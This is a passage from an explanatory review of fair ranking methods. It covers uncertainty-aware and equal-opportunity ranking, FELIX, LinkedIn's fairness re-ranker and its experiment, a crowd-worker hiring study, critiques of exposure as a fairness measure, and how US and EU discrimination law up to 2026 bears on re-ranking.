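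Two of the tests don't fit the conditions they are meant to check. Rank correlation measures only order, so scores could pass the comparability test even if their proportions were badly wrong. The availability test compares continuous scores with at most five grades, so even very good scores would probably fail it.

Errors in inferred relevance had little effect on measured group fairness in the main experiment. On one artificial dataset, the ratio between the groups' exposure per unit of relevance was 3.42 with true relevance and 3.41 with inferred relevance. On the other artificial dataset, the error ranged from −0.10 to 0.12 when the groups differed in size, so a system could look fairer or less fair than it was.

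### Uncertainty about individuals

Even a score that is right on average doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is for each person. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that a ranking should reflect this uncertainty, so a person with a 60% chance of being among the ten best candidates should appear in the top ten at least 60% of the time.

Suppose the relevance estimates for the first two software engineers, 0.82 and 0.81, have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability that Man 1 is better than Man 2 is then only about 56%. If they are the only two candidates, sorting always puts Man 1 first, whereas the fair rule puts him first in about 56% of lists.

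Thompson sampling does this by drawing a possible relevance for each person from the model's distribution and sorting by the draws. A site can also relax the rule by a factor φ. At φ = 0.5, a person with a 60% chance of belonging in the top ten must appear there at least 30% of the time. A linear program then finds the most useful randomised ranking that meets the relaxed rule.

In tests on sets of 40 films, full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. The loss was small partly because the ratings left a lot of uncertainty, so sorting by average rating wasn't very accurate either.

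The rule depends on the model of uncertainty. If wealthy applicants' test scores overstate their ability and the model doesn't account for that, the ranking will be biased in their favor. Singh and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage because it puts the moral assumptions in one place, where others can inspect and dispute them.

### When the model knows one group better

Uncertainty can also disadvantage a whole group. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, describe a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has good data on the 10,000 majority applicants, so it gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 10% chance.

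These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, meaning one in ten of the people with a 10% chance of being qualified is qualified. But if staff read applications in order of probability and stop once they have found 500 qualified people, they never reach the minority. The table shows the expected results of four ways of ordering the applications. Thompson sampling here draws "qualified" or "not qualified" for each applicant and puts those drawn as qualified first, in random order.

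| Order of reading | Applications read | Qualified majority applicants found (of 990) | Qualified minority applicants found (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By probability | 556 | 500 (51%) | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 (49%) | 11 (5%) |
| Thompson sampling | 716 | 488 (49%) | 12 (6%) |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,303 | 416 (42%) | 84 (42%) |

Proportional counts hardly help because most of the minority applicants whom staff read are unqualified, and the model can't identify them. Rastogi and Joachims's Equal-Opportunity Ranking aims to include the same share of each group's qualified people in every prefix of the ranking. It sorts each group by probability of being qualified and fills each place from whichever group keeps the two shares closest. The college must read more than twice as many applications as it would if it sorted all applicants together by probability,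 but the extra reading also gives it data for a better model.

The method doesn't require a protected group or a target share. Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap between the two groups' shares has an upper limit that depends only on the candidates' probabilities. For the college, this limit is 0.07 percentage points.

One set of simulations had about 30 candidates per group, and the model's relevance estimates were much more certain for one group than the other. The gap summed over all prefixes was 1.1 for Equal-Opportunity Ranking, 15.4 for sorting, 13.3 for FA\*IR, 11.1 for proportional counts and 9.2 for merit-based exposure. This comparison favours Equal-Opportunity Ranking because it minimises the gap directly. A more informative result is that it kept 86% of sorting's advantage over random order in finding relevant candidates early.

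The method also kept the gap close to zero on US census records, where a trained model supplied the probabilities and the true labels were available for checking. It assumes that the probabilities are calibrated within each group and that human reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers underrate minority applicants, they may still reject those applicants after the method moves them up the list and their applications are read.

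### When one item changes attention to the others

Most exposure rules assume that attention depends only on position, but an unusual item, such as a heavily cited paper among little-known ones, can draw users' attention from elsewhere in the list. Errors in estimated attention also affect the relevance estimates that methods such as FULTR derive from clicks. Suppose 40% of users would find an item relevant and 60% examine it, but the attention model assumes that only 30% examine it. Then 24% of users click the item, and dividing by 0.3 gives an estimated relevance of 0.8, twice the true value.

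*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* presents FELIX, a method that shows such lists less often instead of trying to estimate their exposure. It takes advantage of the different ways to split the linear program's matrix into lists:

1. Solve Singh and Joachims's linear program for the visible positions and split the result into lists.
2. Keep the lists without an outlier.
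3. Add the remaining lists back together, weighted by their probabilities, and split the sum again, which can put the items into different combinations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep whatever lists remain.

The matrix stays the same, so estimated utility and exposure do too. In the experiments, a paper was an outlier if its citation count was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average of the ten papers shown. If nine papers have 10 citations and one has 500, the paper with 500 is 3 standard deviations above average. If a second paper with 500 citations replaces one with 10, both are 2 standard deviations above average, so neither is an outlier.

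The table shows the probability that a list of ten papers contained an outlier in academic search data from the TREC track. OMIT is an earlier method that adds a penalty for outliers to the linear program.

| Method | 2020 data | 2019 data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plackett-Luce ranking | 47% | 35% |
| Linear program, split once | 39% | 30% |
| OMIT | 33% | 23% |
| FELIX, 20 rounds | 20% | 12% |

FELIX had about the same NDCG and fairness as the linear program split once. The 2019 result is less reliable because the researchers had to pad short lists with irrelevant papers. They also calculated fairness from position weights instead of observing users, so the experiments show that FELIX reduces outliers, but they don't show how much closer actual attention comes to its target.

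FELIX needs many candidate lists. It worked better with more of them, and most of the gain came within 5 to 20 rounds. With only two groups, the linear program often mixes just two orderings, so FELIX has few lists to choose from. It therefore suits individual fairness or larger numbers of groups. It also can't correct for differences in attention between users.

### Which methods depend on which inputs

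| Method | Group labels | Relevance | Attention weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FA\*IR and count limits | For every candidate | To choose and order candidates | Not in the fairness rule |
| Linear program, equal exposure | For every candidate | For utility only | In the fairness rule |
| Linear program or FairCo, merit-based exposure | For group fairness | In the fairness rule | In the fairness rule |
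| Equity of attention | None | In the fairness rule | In the fairness rule |
| DELTR | In training, and in use if group is a feature | In the ranking loss | Only the weight of first place |
| Fair-PG-Rank and FULTR | In training, for group fairness | In the fairness rule | In the fairness rule |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | For every candidate | As calibrated probabilities, in the fairness rule | None |

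An input error harms fairness most when the fairness rule uses that input. If relevance scores understate women's ability, the linear program for equal exposure produces a less useful list but still gives men and women equal exposure. Under merit-based exposure, the same error lowers women's share of exposure. Equal exposure fails when the group labels or attention weights are wrong, and a site can miss those errors if it checks its results with the same labels and weights.

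## Effects on the people ranked, and the law

Even with accurate group labels, relevance scores and attention estimates, a ranking method controls only what employers see. Employers still decide whom to contact and hire, and they may pass over the people a fairer list moves up.

### LinkedIn's re-ranker

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the re-ranker that LinkedIn built for LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool employers use to search the site's members for candidates. Each gender's target share, p, is its share of all the members who match the recruiter's search. Each gender must have at least pk (rounded down) and at most pk (rounded up) of the first k places.

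The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, DetGreedy takes that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest scorer from any gender still below its maximum. For the six software engineers, this produces the same alternating list as a cap of half. The rule is stricter than FA\*IR's because it makes no allowance for chance. At p = 0.5, it requires at least one woman in the first two places, while FA\*IR without correction requires at least one in the first four.

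DetGreedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups, provided no group runs out of candidates, but it can fail with four. Suppose the targets are 35%, 35%, 15% and 15%, and the two small groups take the first two places because they have the highest scorers. Both large groups then need the third place to meet their minimums, and only one can have it.

LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A randomly chosen half received re-ranked results.

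| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | within 1% |

MinSkew is the natural logarithm of a gender's actual share divided by its target share, for the gender that falls further short. The averages correspond to shortfalls of about 23% and 1%. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all Recruiter users.

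The unchanged totals suggest that re-ranking did not make the tool less useful to recruiters. Geyik and colleagues don't break the figures down by gender, so the totals don't show whether women received more messages. They also report nothing about interviews or hires. LinkedIn used inferred gender both to re-rank candidates and to measure representation.

### LinkedIn since 2019

Because the target comes from the recruiter's own search, re-ranking can't help women whom the search criteria exclude. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reported on Diversity Nudges, a LinkedIn feature that applies to the search itself. It alerts recruiters when a search has an uneven gender balance and suggests skills, locations or companies to add.

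*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy that separates equal treatment from equitable outcomes. The policy requires LinkedIn's models to treat members equally by default. In recruiter search, this means that candidates with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group. Representative re-ranking is a separate product decision. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment may preserve existing inequalities, and call this a conscious choice.

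For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran identical recruiter searches on five consecutive days and inferred candidates' gender and race. In many searches, minority groups had less than their share of the early positions, and some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others'. The researchers did not see a diversity nudge in any search.

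Rounding could explain part of the shortfall even if the 2019 rule still applied. For a group that makes up 5% of the matching candidates, the minimum rounds down to zero throughout the first 19 places. Mistakes in the inferred labels could also contribute.

LinkedIn has self-reported race data on only about 6% of its US members. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes the company's measurement methods, rejects this sample as too sparse and self-selected for general use. Re-ranking by race would therefore have to rely on inferred labels.

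### Whom people chose

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) tested how DetGreedy affects hiring choices. The study recruited 1,079 US crowd workers to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, one for moving assistance, one for event staffing and one for shopping, and picked four people from each in order of preference.

The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. Each profile gave the candidate's number of completed jobs, percentage of positive reviews and reliability percentage. Every list had seven men and three women, and most of the women were in the lower half. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a re-ranked one. About half of the participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped.

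The table shows the women's share of choices in the lists with the original genders.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit / random / re-ranked | All four choices: TaskRabbit / random / re-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving assistance | 10.3% / 22.0% / 27.7% | 23.3% / 27.3% / 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% / 22.3% / 28.7% | 29.9% / 30.5% / 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% / 24.5% / 27.8% | 28.5% / 31.3% / 32.9% |

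Re-ranking greatly increased the women's share of first choices, but it added only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points to their share of all choices. For moving and shopping, random order alone produced most of that smaller gain.

The effect also varied with the candidates. This table shows the women's share of all four choices under TaskRabbit's order and after re-ranking:

| Candidates | Moving assistance | Event staffing | Shopping |
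| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men had completed far more jobs | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.4% → 22.9% | 19.7% → 25.8% |
| Similar profiles, women in the last three places | 11.9% → 21.6% | 22.1% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 24.1% |
| Women had slightly stronger profiles | 41.4% → 45.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 46.7% → 48.7% |

Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking works best when the women's profiles resemble the men's, and that it does little when employers already choose women at a similar rate. The second conclusion doesn't hold for first choices. In the third set, one woman had completed more jobs than anyone else on the list. Re-ranking moved her from sixth place to second, and the women's share of first choices for moving jobs rose from 25% to 61%. The comparisons between sets are exploratory, since each figure comes from about 60 participants and one of the statistical tests showed no significant interactions.

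The swapped lists show the participants' own preferences. In the re-ranked version of the first set, three men with the same profiles and places as the three women got 23.3% of the choices for moving jobs, and the women got 18.4%. For event staffing, the men got 17.8% and the women 22.9%. In a sample of 100 detailed comments, about one in eight also described deliberately trying to balance the genders.

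The re-ranking probably favoured women more than the paper states. Sühr and colleagues give the target for women as 42%, which is women's share of TaskRabbit workers. With that target, DetGreedy would put women in places three, five and eight of every list. The paper's appendix instead shows them in places two, four and six, which matches a target of 58%, the men's share.

The participants were not hiring anyone for themselves, and the researchers had picked lists in which women ranked low, where re-ranking can help most. But all ten candidates fitted on one page, and re-ranking might matter more in a long list whose later pages nobody opens.

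### What exposure leaves out

Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, criticise the field for treating exposure as if it were income or a job. In one of their examples, a site shows workers from two groups, red and blue, to two employers:

| Place | Attention | Employer 1 sees | Employer 2 sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | Red | Blue |
| 2 | 0.3 | Blue | Red |
| 3 | 0.1 | Blue | Red |

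Each group's exposure adds up to 1. But if employer 2 ignores blue workers, the two red workers on that list get the attention given to first and second place. The red group's total is then 1.5 and the blue group's is 0.4.

The value of exposure also depends on when it occurs. Suppose two news agencies cover the same event, and a site ranks one first (exposure 0.6) and the other second (0.4), then reverses the order an hour later. Both agencies receive a total exposure of 1.0, but if interest in the event has halved by the time the order is reversed, the first agency's exposure is worth 0.8 and the second's 0.7.

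Exposure also spills over between lists. In another example, a shop recommends five products equally often, but a fifth of the visitors to each product page follow links to similar products. Each product's share of exposure would otherwise be 20%, but the shares now range from 16% to 24%, depending on how many pages link to each product. Extra exposure can also compound, as on the news site in Morik and colleagues' example.

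If a rule gives every item a fair share of exposure, sellers can gain by listing copies of their items. When two sellers each have two equally relevant items, each seller gets half the exposure. If one of them lists a copy of an item, that seller has three of the five items and gets 60%. Patro and colleagues suggest basing relevance partly on things that are hard to copy, such as the number of reviews. A site could also divide exposure among sellers instead of items, but only if it can tell who is behind each listing.

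These examples show that the problems can occur, but not that they are common. Patro and colleagues recommend simulations and datasets that record how rankings and users' behaviour change over time. Behzad and colleagues cite a simulation study by Akpinar and colleagues of systems that suggest new contacts. Rules that equalised exposure or utility looked fair in aggregate but left minority groups further and further behind in network size.

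### Ranking by impact

One response to this criticism is to measure the benefit itself. Saito and Joachims define an item's impact as what it gains from the rankings, such as clicks, bookings or revenue. For individual fairness, they propose that no item should gain by exchanging its positions with another item's, and that no item should do worse than it would in a random order.

In the example with two users and two items, proportional exposure fails both conditions. It gives item B an impact of 0.28, which is less than B would get from a random order and less than the 0.42 it would get in item A's places. Maximising the product of the impacts meets both conditions. It shows A to user 1 and B to user 2, for impacts of 0.8 and 0.4. The total value to users is then 1.20, compared with 1.23 under proportional exposure and 1.30 under sorting.

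They also ran simulations with 100 users and 50 items. When differences in popularity were largest, 80% of items had over 10% less impact under sorting than in a random order, compared with 40% under proportional exposure and almost none under the new method. Users got less value from the new method, and the difference grew with the popularity gap. A version that gives more weight to popular items kept the value to users within about 4% of what proportional exposure gave them, and reduced envy between items by more than 40%.

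The method can respond to discrimination only if the measure of impact reflects it. The simulations counted views by users who would find the item relevant, a measure that would miss employer 2's refusal to consider blue workers. A site that measured actual attention would end up showing blue workers mainly to employer 1. The workers' prospects would improve, but employer 2 would see almost none of them.

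### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters. Using the results would have meant promoting no Black firefighters. The Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, a decision made because of race, and that the city could justify it only with strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Disparate impact is lawful if its cause is closely enough related to job performance.

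Zehlike and colleagues argue in the DELTR paper that re-ranking repeats New Haven's mistake by rejecting the scores from a lawful procedure on the basis of group membership. They see fair training as covered by the Court's statement that employers may consider racial impact when designing a test.

Some legal scholarship supports the second part of this argument. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues that employers should be able to take bias into account when designing a screening algorithm, because the design happens before the algorithm is used and candidates can't prepare for it as they would for an exam. But the paper warns that courts are unlikely to accept hiring by "reflexive adherence to a numerical standard". That is a concern for rules that fix group counts in every prefix, although a rule about a list of search results still leaves the hiring decision to the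 employer.

The line between training and re-ranking is less clear than Zehlike and colleagues suggest. A site can adopt a re-ranker before it scores anyone, so the re-ranker doesn't take away a place that a candidate has already earned. DELTR, meanwhile, used the protected attribute as a feature in all its experiments. According to *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), using a protected attribute to predict something unobserved, such as productivity, violates the ban on decisions made because of that attribute. The paper treats *Ricci* as part of a wider shift towards anticlassification, the principle that the government should not classify people by race or gender.

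It therefore probably matters more whether a method uses a candidate's group to set that candidate's place than when the designers intervene. This makes it easier to defend a model trained with a fairness penalty but without the group as a feature, or a weighted sum like Asudeh and colleagues'. But designers still choose these models partly for their effect on groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that it is generally impossible to eliminate both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

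LinkedIn's policy is the opposite of what Zehlike and colleagues prefer. When a correction needs demographic data, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues generally prefer post-processing because its effects are easier to see and account for.

### US policy in 2026

Federal agencies have acted against both disparate-impact claims and voluntary preferences. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the main federal law against job discrimination, to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims. In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would stop investigating them, according to a letter from the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats.

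In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the opinion would presume tests and other selection procedures to be job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

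At the end of that month, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand. The EEOC also planned to rescind its guidelines on how employers can show that a selection procedure is job-related. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected to be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027.

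None of these steps repeals the statute's disparate-impact provision, so job applicants can still sue over a ranker that disadvantages their group. An employer who responds by re-ranking candidates by race or sex now has less protection against claims from the people who move down.

### European law

EU law more explicitly allows preferential measures, which it calls positive action. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages at work to the under-represented sex. But the EU's Court of Justice has limited automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that always favoured the woman when two candidates were equally qualified. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for reasons specific to the male candidate.

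The ruling closest to a search ranking may be *Badeck* (2000), in which the court accepted guaranteed interviews for qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. An interview, like a high place in a list, gives a candidate a chance at the job, not the job itself. But a re-ranker automatically puts some lower-scoring candidates above higher-scoring ones, which goes further than a preference between equals.

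The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems include checking training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Article 10(5) of the Act allows providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit audits and fair training better than re-ranking by ethnicity, which requires each candidate's ethnicity for every search. Sex is not in this category, but Patro and colleagues warn that the EU's general rule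 against collecting more personal data than necessary could also keep sites from recording it.
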